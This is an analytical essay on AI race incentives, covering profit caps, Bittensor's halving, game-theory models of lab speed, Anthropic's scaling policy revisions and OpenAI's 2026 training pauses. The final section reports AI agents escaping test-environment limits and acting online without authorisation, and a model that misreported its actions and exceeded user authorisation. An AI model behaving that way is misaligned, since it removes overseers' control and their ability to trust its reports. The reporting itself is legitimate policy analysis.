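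The cap failed for much the same reason as Medicare's payment formula: the people it restrained could change it. OpenAI wanted more capital, investors wanted higher returns, and the public, who were supposed to benefit from the excess, had no vote. Attorneys general had some power over the restructuring, but they did not save the cap. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that had objected to OpenAI's original plan, credits them with most of the improvements in the final version, which OpenAI can't weaken without risking legal action.

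Nobody appears to have measured whether the cap made OpenAI more careful while it lasted. The effect would be hard to detect, because a limit on returns of 100 times the investment matters only if a company becomes enormously valuable, and OpenAI faced competition long before that.

A contract can also limit an investor's income for reasons unrelated to safety. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI will stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the payments total $38 billion. This leaves more for other shareholders and, according to the report, could help OpenAI attract investors before it sells shares to the public. The cap would not reduce OpenAI's profit from beating its rivals.

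### Bittensor's first halving

Bittensor, founded in 2019, is a network that pays people for machine-learning work and copies Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins. It consists of 128 subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting the shapes of proteins. Workers do the task, validators score the results, and the network pays both. Bittensor calls its workers miners, although they don't maintain a ledger as Bitcoin's miners do.

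Bittensor's first halving, in mid-December 2025, cut the issue of new coins, called TAO, from 7,200 to 3,600 a day (Weiss, 2025, *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer*). The price was then about $272, down 5.5% in a day, so the daily issue was worth about $2.1 million before the halving and $1 million after it. By March 2026 the price had recovered to $345, but the daily issue was still worth only $1.2 million.

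Some of the work Bittensor pays for is a kind of safety work. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a subnet where some workers submit programs that detect AI-generated media and others supply the fakes. The suppliers earn an extra, delayed reward when their fakes fool the current detectors, so the test keeps up with the newest generators. This work has no natural end, so it is a bad match for a reward that shrinks towards zero.

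Bittensor's halving didn't directly cut anyone's pay, so it is less of a natural experiment on what a scheduled cut does to AI work than it looks. Since February 2025, each subnet has had its own token, which it uses to pay its workers, validators and owner. They can exchange it for TAO through a pool, an automated market that holds both. The halving reduced the amounts that the network adds to these pools, but participants kept receiving as many subnet tokens as before, according to Bittensor's documentation. Their rewards will halve only when their subnet has issued 10.5 million tokens. In *State of Bittensor*, Gaspar (2026) expects the oldest subnets to reach that point in 2027 at the earliest.

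Before the halving, people in the industry told DL News reporter Craig that profit margins would tighten for a while and work would move to the best performers. No published study appears to have tested these predictions or measured any effect of the halving on participation or quality.

One paper, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026), measured how the TAO halving affected prices by comparing the returns on small and large subnets' tokens. Small subnets' tokens outperformed by 1.17% a day before the halving and by 0.51% after it. Maymin argues that the same amount of new TAO moves the price more in a small pool than in a large one, so halving the new TAO should halve the gap.

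The result is fragile because the difference is statistically significant for windows of 45 or 60 days around the halving, but not for 30 days, 90 days or the whole period. Bittensor had also changed how it divides TAO among subnets a month before the halving. Its documentation casts some doubt on the explanation, since it describes the additions to each pool as balanced to keep the price the same. Maymin discloses co-owning a project on the network.

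On 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens that would have gone to workers, according to Gaspar, who also owns a business that benefits from interest in Bittensor. The halving probably didn't cause this. The rule introduced in November 2025 gave more TAO to subnets whose tokens people were buying and less to those whose tokens they were selling. Workers tend to sell what they earn, so a subnet could increase its income by not paying them. Also in April 2026, Covenant, the company behind three of the 15 largest subnets, left the network over a dispute about who controlled it.

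By August, Bittensor's *Emissions* described another rule, under which a subnet that withholds its workers' pay receives less TAO. This was the third way of dividing the coins in about 18 months, while the limit of 21 million and the halvings did not change. Deciding which work deserves coins is much harder than calculating how many to issue, and a fund for AI safety would face the same problem.

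Bittensor had this difficulty well before the halving. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) uses 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025 to compare each participant's reward with its score and with its stake, the coins it had deposited. For workers, reward mostly had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with score. The scores themselves measure agreement among validators, which may differ from real quality. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, but the pattern is strong enough that I don't expect Bittensor's payments to reveal much about how good work responds to a pay cut.

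### How the prize makes labs race

Nobody has tried to shrink the prize for leadership in AI, so the evidence on doing so comes from theory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that devotes more reaches the end of this period sooner, but safety knowledge has less time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

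Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. For example, a cumulative hazard of 0.12 means the probability of a catastrophe during that period is about 11%.

The baseline has three labs. If they avoid a catastrophe, each has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*. With equal chances of winning it, each lab can expect 2*B*. One lab then considers taking an extra month.

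The delay makes the lab less likely to win. In the model, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where κ = 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A month's delay lowers the lab's one-in-three chance of winning by about 1.67 percentage points. On a prize of 3*B*, that is a loss of 0.05*B*, or 2.5% of the 2*B* it expected. Receiving its money a month later costs another 0.25%, the monthly discount rate, for a total of 2.75%.

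In return, the delay reduces the hazard. But this lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so it gets only a third of the reduction that would follow if all three slowed down. The delay is worthwhile for it only if a month's delay by everyone would lower cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. Gan calls this threshold the hurdle and rounds it to 8.3%. For *N* labs and a discount rate *r*, it is:

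hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where π = Π ÷ (Π + *NB*)

Π is the prize, and π is its share of everything the labs stand to gain, which is one half in the baseline. Discounting and the labs' neglect of the risk they impose on one another contribute 0.75%, and the contest for the prize contributes the other 7.5%. The hurdle would be only 0.25% for a rule that delayed every lab equally, because it would leave their chances of winning unchanged.

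Halving the prize lowers the hurdle from 8.25% to 5.75%, and a second halving lowers it to 3.75%. The hurdle falls by less than half each time, partly because the labs' other business keeps its value.

Even a large cut in the prize would leave a very dangerous race in Gan's model. When π is 0.25, which corresponds to cutting the prize by two-thirds, the labs put 8.4% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%. The paper doesn't calculate the effect of a single halving, but its results for similar hurdles imply a probability of catastrophe between 53% and 66%.

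Making an early lead less decisive would also help. If κ were half as large, perhaps because customers could easily switch to a later model, the probability would fall to 49% with the prize unchanged.

More spending on safety would also lower the probability. In the baseline, safety research gets 5% of computing power. When Gan raises this to 25% at every lab, the labs race faster in response, but the probability still drops to 53.6%, nearly as low as when two-thirds of the prize is removed. A tax on AI profits could therefore undo much of its own benefit if labs paid it by cutting their safety teams. Gan sets safety spending rather than letting the labs choose it, so the model can't show how likely this is.

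These numbers describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. The 75% probability and the 18-month race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research, and the prize's large role is therefore partly built into the result. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the fitted hurdle is only 1.7% and the contest for the prize explains less of the danger. The model also holds each lab's research share constant throughout the race and leaves out what labs earn from customers during that time.

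### A prize that is known to be shrinking

In Gan's model the prize is worth the same whenever a lab arrives. A published timetable of cuts would change that. The following calculation is not in the paper. It extends the model by letting the prize shrink at a rate δ each month until a lab arrives, so that a month's delay also costs the lab a fraction δ of whatever it might win. The hurdle becomes:

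hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π + *N*δπ

If the prize halves every four years, as Bitcoin's subsidy does, δ is about 1.44% a month. The table compares a prize that has settled at a given size with one that is currently the same size but still shrinking.

| Prize | π | Hurdle if the prize stays there | Hurdle if it is still shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3*B* | 0.50 | 8.25% | 10.4% |
| 1.5*B* (after 4 years) | 0.33 | 5.75% | 7.2% |
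| 0.75*B* (after 8 years) | 0.20 | 3.75% | 4.6% |

A smaller prize slows labs down, but knowing that the prize is shrinking makes them hurry, and at first the second effect is stronger. The hurdle starts at 10.4% and takes about 32 months to fall to the 8.25% that labs would face with no timetable. Gan's race lasts only 18 months, and a lab that arrived in month 18 would still face a hurdle of about 9.2%. If the timetable and the race began together, the timetable would therefore make things worse. In the paper's figures, a hurdle of 8.9% is already enough for labs to put 75% of their computing power into research, with a 79% probability of catastrophe.

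Cutting faster doesn't solve this. If the prize halved every year, the hurdle at 18 months would again be about 9.2%, because the smaller prize would be shrinking faster. The result is even worse in the version of the model where full speed carries a 25% risk. An early lead matters less in that version and most of the pressure comes from the timetable, so the hurdle would take almost ten years to return to its starting point. These figures come only from the condition for a lab's best choice at the margin, without the wider numerical checks that Gan ran on the original model.

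Bitcoin's subsidy falls in sudden steps, and cutting AI rewards the same way would make labs rush most just before each cut. For example, a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning might expect to finish just after the prize halves from 3*B* to 1.5*B*. Its expected total would then be 1.5*B*, but it could raise that to 2*B* by rushing to finish just before the cut. Rushing would still have the higher expected value if it added a 20% chance of catastrophe, since an 80% chance of 2*B* is worth 1.6*B*. In Bitcoin, the difficulty adjustment largely prevents such a rush.

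A single immediate cut would lower the hurdle without this side effect. But a legislature has to debate a tax in public, which gives labs time to react, and labs would expect another cut after the first surprise.

The haste also depends on whether a lab that arrives early keeps the better terms, as the calculation above assumes. If a tax on the leader's profits instead rose on the same dates for everyone, including a lab that had already won, the prize would be smaller from the first day, because most of the profits would come later and bear the higher rates. If those profits last ten years and the share that the winner keeps halves every four years, the hurdle starts at about 7%, below the original 8.25%. If they last only five years, it starts at about 8.5%, and the timetable again does slight harm at first. Bitcoin's miners keep every coin they earned before a halving, and OpenAI's first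 investors were promised a higher cap than later ones, but a timetable for AI profits would have to drop these better terms for early arrivals.

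## What happens when competitors do not follow

A miner can follow Bitcoin's halving schedule without worrying about whether others will, because a block that breaks the rules is worthless and a rival who mines one only wastes electricity. A lab that slows down under an agreement has good reason to worry, because an AI model trained in breach of the agreement works as well as any other. In Gan's model of three competing labs, a lab that gets a year ahead of the other two raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%, whether or not it cheated to get there.

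### One lab slows down alone

In Gan's main scenario, a shared rule that maximised the three labs' combined expected profit would cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 0.06%. The same progress would take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Gan also calculates what happens if only one lab slows down and the other two respond in their own interest.

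| Research share of the lab that slows | Research share its rivals choose | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopt the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, a lab that acts alone achieves less than a third of what a common rule would. Most of the shortfall arises because each lab accounts for a third of the hazard, so a lab that almost stops leaves the other two-thirds in place. If its rivals ignored it and stayed at 50%, the probability of a catastrophe would be about 61%. The rivals instead slow to 35%, because each now has nearly an even chance of the prize and therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe.

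The lab that slows down finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls to about 1%. The next table compares a lab's expected payoff in four situations, in units of *B*, the value of its business without the prize. The payoffs follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

| What one lab does | What its two rivals do | Probability of catastrophe | The lab's expected payoff |
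|---|---|---|---|
| Races (50%) | Race (50%) | 75% | 0.48*B* |
| Slows (0.06%) | Race (35%) | 57% | 0.38*B* |
| Slows (0.06%) | Slow (0.06%) | 6% | 1.59*B* |
| Races (50%) | Slow (0.06%) | 39% | 2.24*B* |

In the model, if all three labs slow down, each expects more than three times what it would get if all three raced. But a lab does even better by racing while the others slow, even though this raises the probability of a catastrophe from 6% to 39%. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the mining pools that kept expanding in 2018. The model leaves out the staff and investors who might abandon a lab that slowed alone, as miners abandoned Bitcoin Cash when it cut its reward before Bitcoin did in 2020.

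These are scenario numbers, and 75% is the upper end of the range Gan considers. At the lower end, racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, and a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Gan doesn't report the probability if only one lab holds back. If its rivals stayed at 50%, the same arithmetic gives about 18.5%, so the reduction is again less than a third of what the common rule achieves. Lone restraint is weak in both cases mainly because the lab is only one of three.

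Shrinking the prize through a reward schedule may make rivals less willing to follow a lab that slows down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is worth more than 3*B*, and by speeding up if it is worth less. The baseline prize is exactly 3*B*, so one halving would put it below this threshold. A lab that then slowed slightly would cause its two rivals to speed up slightly, although all three would still be racing less hard than before the halving.

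Gan does find an arrangement that would make breaking the rules almost as pointless for a lab as it is for a miner. If every lab published its capability research immediately, a lab that sped up would also speed up its rivals and gain no lead. The labs would then choose the same pace that a common rule would have set. In practice, labs could publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign competitors would also benefit from the published research. The model also covers only the danger of losing control over AI, and leaves out the danger that people might misuse the published research.

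### Why rivals might hold back anyway

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one speed for the whole race and cannot react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment, and their results are the best theoretical reason to doubt that defection is inevitable.

In this model, a firm can develop at any speed from zero (a pause) to one. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or in society's readiness, advances at a steady speed *g* between zero and one. Disaster cannot happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm moves above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard may grow as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

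A firm that races always develops at full speed, while a firm that paces adjusts to the situation. When two pacing firms are level, they advance together along the safety threshold, and if they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. When one is behind, it develops at full speed until it draws level, while the leader decides when to stop and wait.

Whether pacing can last depends on the hazard. Suppose racing raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, its rival's racing lowers that profit by 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. For simplicity, suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

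| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Strategies that can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

When the hazard of a disaster is below 5%, both firms prefer to race. Their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace, and for them the extra growth outweighs the risk. The public may see this differently, because the firms count only their own lost profits in a disaster.

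When the hazard is above 10%, a leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. By waiting at the threshold, it gives up 10 percentage points of growth a year but removes a larger hazard. Only the most capable system creates danger in this model, so the leader can remove all the danger by itself until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the hazard, and one lab's restraint directly removes at most a third of it. Lone restraint therefore looks much more useful if one company is clearly ahead than if several are close together.

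Between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather pace, but whether they do depends on what each expects from the other. Both will pace if each expects the other to pace and to race forever after any breach. If each expects the other to race, both will race, and neither can change this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows for a while against a rival committed to racing loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits, but that is enough to make it race. A public agreement could help in this range even without a penalty, because both firms already want to pace and lack only confidence that the other will.

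A Bitcoin-style timetable would not supply that confidence and could make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh do not draw this conclusion themselves; it is an inference from their model. Suppose both firms paid a rising tax on profits, so that the share they kept halved every four years. They would behave as if they discounted future profits by an extra 17% a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience makes pacing harder to sustain when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because the worst hazards come late in a race and impatient firms give them less weight. If the hazard is constant, the timetable does not change which strategies can last.

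A flat tax would make no difference either, since it reduces the gains from racing and the losses from a disaster by the same proportion. A tax that took a larger share of higher profits could help, because each advance in capability would then add less to after-tax profit.

Real companies may not meet the conditions for pacing. The two firms in the model agree on how large the hazard is and can see where the safety threshold lies. AI companies disagree about the danger, and in the example above, a firm that put the hazard at 2% a year would probably race no matter how worried its rival was. The threshold in the model also advances at no cost to the firms, whereas labs pay for much of the safety research themselves.

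Pacing also has to start early. A leader already far above the threshold keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because its existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. A long wait would give up years of growth without immediately making them safe.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the middle range, pacing works only if each firm can tell when the other speeds up. Bitcoin's nodes can detect an oversized reward claim as soon as a miner broadcasts the block, but AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk.

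A firm that cheats can race during the delay before its rival notices, while the rival keeps pacing. The rival then races too, but with both at full speed, the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster ends the race. The threat of retaliation still deters cheating if the delay is short. A longer delay gives the cheater a bigger lead, and beyond some length cheating becomes the better choice.

Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can still work. In the example above, with profits discounted at 12% a year, that is about 17 months if the hazard is 5.5% a year and six and a half years if it is 7%. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay, and if it is above the upper one, pacing can work with any delay. AI companies' fortunes change much faster than those in the example. If every rate were five times as high, the 17-month limit would shrink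 to three and a half months.

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough for both firms to prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.

### How people and language models play the race

Unlike the firms in these models, people do not calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for their experiment, and 340 completed it. Each pair played at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, the game had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

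Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the group's ceiling multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a 90% ceiling and nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would average fewer than 7.

But a player whose opponent always chose Safe could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice. That choice carried a 10% risk of losing everything and earned about 99 points on average. A high ceiling therefore made always choosing Unsafe a very poor strategy but left a strong temptation to choose it once.

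Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both the 60% and the 90% ceiling, and neither of the preregistered predictions held. The researchers later added a group with a 10% ceiling, which chose Unsafe significantly more often, at 64%, so a serious penalty may deter some people even if making it harsher adds nothing. However, the groups played at different times and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players in the 10% group but only 23% in the 60% group.

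The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is fragile. After both players chose Safe in a round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. By the usual standard, this result is barely statistically significant if the analysis accounts for the player's first choice (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). The pattern slightly reversed after a player chose Unsafe against an opponent who chose Safe.

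There is much stronger evidence that players tend to copy their opponent's last move. They were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so, which also gives some hope for pacing. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that one player's restraint causes the other's.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Human players varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

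Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded to the penalty much more than people did. It almost always chose Unsafe under the 10% ceiling and almost never under the 90% one. This is closer to Fernández Domingos and Han's theory of the game, which assumes that players imitate whoever does best. At its main settings, the theory predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time under a 10% ceiling, 98% under 60% and 2% under 90%. The theory's predictions came close to the human results only after the researchers allowed for a lot of random behaviour.

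The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano did so about 85% of the time in either position. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

Pham and colleagues varied the description of the executive in five of their seven models. Changing it from very cautious to very keen on risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Human players' own appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

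It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main test of understanding used a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. The game's results are therefore weak evidence of what an AI system would advise a company to do in a real race.

### Pledges that bind only if both sides sign

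Players who copy their opponents show restraint only when their opponents do. A pledge can make this condition explicit by taking effect only if the rival signs too. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such pledges in a population of developers who compete in pairs and gradually copy whoever does best.

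A safe developer pays a cost and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and advances at a higher speed *s*, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The outcome without pledges or penalties depends on the probability of that disaster. If *s* is 1.5, there are three cases:

- **Below 33%** (1 − 1/*s*), unsafe development spreads and is also better for the developers as a group, because the extra speed outweighs the losses.
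- **From 33% to 78%**, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- **Above 78%** (1 − 1/(3*s*)), safe development spreads without any help.

Punishing every unsafe developer helps when the risk is moderate but discourages useful innovation when the risk is low. Regulators may not know how risky a new technology is until companies use it widely. A voluntary pledge avoids this problem because a developer can openly refuse to sign without being punished. Refusing gives it no advantage over developers that offered to sign, because they also develop unsafely when a rival refuses. Sanctions can slow down a developer that signs and then breaks the pledge.

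In the simulations, most developers refuse the pledge when the risk is low, which is the best result for the group. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers sign the pledge, keep it and punish those who break it. At higher risks, most develop safely without signing.

The result holds only if the sanction hurts the cheat much more than the punisher. In the favourable case, the cheat's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer, while the punisher loses 0.3 of its own speed. If the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, unsafe development becomes more common in the middle range, and some developers sign and then cheat successfully. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead, so the cheat's rival doesn't have to slow down. Han and colleagues found that this also worked, but less well in the middle range when the institution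 took only 0.5 off the cheat's speed.

A strong enough sanction would make cheating almost as unprofitable as claiming more than the scheduled reward in a Bitcoin block. But someone would have to slow the cheating lab before it finished its model, perhaps by cutting off its computing power.

The model probably makes voluntary pledges look better than they would be for frontier AI. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, so the low-risk case, where unsafe development is treated as best, ignores harm to everyone else. The pledge simulations also involve only two competitors at a time. In earlier work on the same race without pledges, the range of conditions in which safe development spreads on its own disappeared as the number of competitors grew.

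## What AI companies have done with their own promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 without waiting for a rival to sign. The policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind those models' capabilities. The promise stayed in the policy for 29 months and is probably the closest any frontier lab has come to a pre-commitment. OpenAI had no timetable for stopping, but it halted some of its most advanced training twice in 2026.

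### A rule with its later steps left blank

Anthropic's policy set conditions, not dates, for introducing stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic had to introduce them if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify the right protection for models several generations away. By contrast, Bitcoin's code specifies the subsidy for a block in 2100 as exactly as for the next one.

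In a retrospective post on the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted to make safeguards a requirement for launching a model, so that its staff would work on them faster, and to encourage other companies to do the same. It already expected that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that by the time they were needed, the dangers would be clear and governments would help.

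Some of these promises worked. To meet its ASL-3 safety standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. This is Anthropic's own account, and its rivals might have written frameworks without its example. Still, the classifiers are evidence that a voluntary rule can change what a company builds, at least while complying is affordable. Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable.

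Anthropic could also rewrite its own rule. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Some of the early revisions followed small failures to comply. In the first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the next version extended the interval to six months. It had also designed some tests without the safety margin the policy required, and it revised the policy to account for this. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

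None of these changes looks sinister. Three days hardly matter, and Anthropic argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed testing. But each time the company's practice differed from its rule, it could change the rule, whereas a Bitcoin miner who claims slightly more than the allowed reward loses the whole block.

### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that dropped the promise to pause.

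Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

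The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, so reaching a threshold would not bring the collective action Anthropic had hoped for. The third was that a company might be unable to provide the highest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which says that level of security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

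The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets "rather than being hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. By April it had met two of the goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

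Anthropic keeps a narrower form of the old promise in an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It would delay its own development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Fudenberg and Koh found that a company gains by slowing down alone in a similar case, when there is a clear leader and the hazard is large. The promise is weak when several labs are close together, because each can honestly deny that it leads. Anthropic also judges for itself whether both conditions are met.

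Three smaller revisions followed by the end of May. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. It also clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" in the threshold for AI research meant the overall progress of AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.2 let the trust that helps govern the company request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, effective from 26 May 2026, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

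### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics said Anthropic broke a promise when version 3.0 dropped its commitment to pause. They argued that such a commitment is unnecessary when pausing requires little sacrifice, or when rivals and governments are pausing too. It was supposed to matter when safeguards lagged and competitors pressed ahead, and Anthropic gave much the same circumstances as its reason for dropping it. Those circumstances were not a surprise, since Anthropic says it foresaw in 2023 that some later safeguards might be out of reach for a single company.

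Most of the benefits had also arrived by then. Anthropic had a reputation for caution, and rivals had written their own policies. The government in Kydland and Prescott's example is in a similar position once the drug company has done its research.

Anthropic can reply that it never presented the policy as permanent. The company called it a living document, logged each revision, and rewrote it before reaching the levels it could not meet, so it did not secretly train a model in breach of its own rule. It considered keeping the promise but defining ASL-4 so loosely that any model would comply, and rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. A pause by one lab might also achieve much less than a common rule, as in Gan's model.

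These replies fairly defend the new policy as a choice made in 2026, but they don't show that the old one was a pre-commitment. If a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise was only a statement of intent, even if the company withdraws it openly. Bitcoin's developers also changed a rule when they repaired the subsidy function in 2014, but they did so some 250 years before anyone could have profited from the flaw. Anthropic revised its policy when its models were already close to the thresholds.

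Critics who wanted Anthropic to keep the old wording still have to explain what it would have required. It firmly committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but ASL-4 was largely undefined, so Anthropic would have had to decide what counted as adequate before it could decide whether it had to pause.

### OpenAI stops training twice

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got around the limits of their test environments and took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI made the first pause public on 18 August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. According to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, a model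 reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI had already announced that it was halting any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks for the newest models it planned to release. In *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai that some of that work had restarted by 18 August, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Meanwhile, OpenAI was using smaller runs to test its safeguards. Altman still expected a new model soon but said that the pause would affect later releases.

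Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). No outside rule or timetable required OpenAI to pause. It paused some training partly because of its own framework, and it judged whether its model had reached the threshold, what had to stop and when it could resume.

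The second pause came on 25 September. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and, according to one of its safety leads, stopped running them entirely. It said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and testing the system further with simulated attacks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the improvements made after the first pause had not been sufficient. Kahn dates that first pause to late July, which means OpenAI had kept it from the public for some time.

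OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, six days after announcing the second pause. The public heard about the restart on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. People outside the company could not check whether these measures were enough.

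OpenAI also held back a finished model, announcing on 28 September that it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of safety test. It did not always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

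### What the pauses cost

OpenAI was already behind Anthropic in revenue, with $6.7 billion from April to June against more than $11.5 billion. Its operating loss for the quarter had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and 刘 reports that some investors were already disappointed. If competition alone decides whether a lab stops, a lab in that position should be the least willing to.

OpenAI probably lost little ground in the market during the first pause. Anthropic had released its last frontier model in early June and OpenAI had followed a month later. By 27 August neither had released another, according to the technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026). OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September. The September delay was more awkward because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day news of the delay broke. Anthropic said the model worked at least 30% faster than its predecessor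 and cost up to 30% less per task. Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range line, competed for the same business customers as the model OpenAI had withheld, though it was not a direct replacement.

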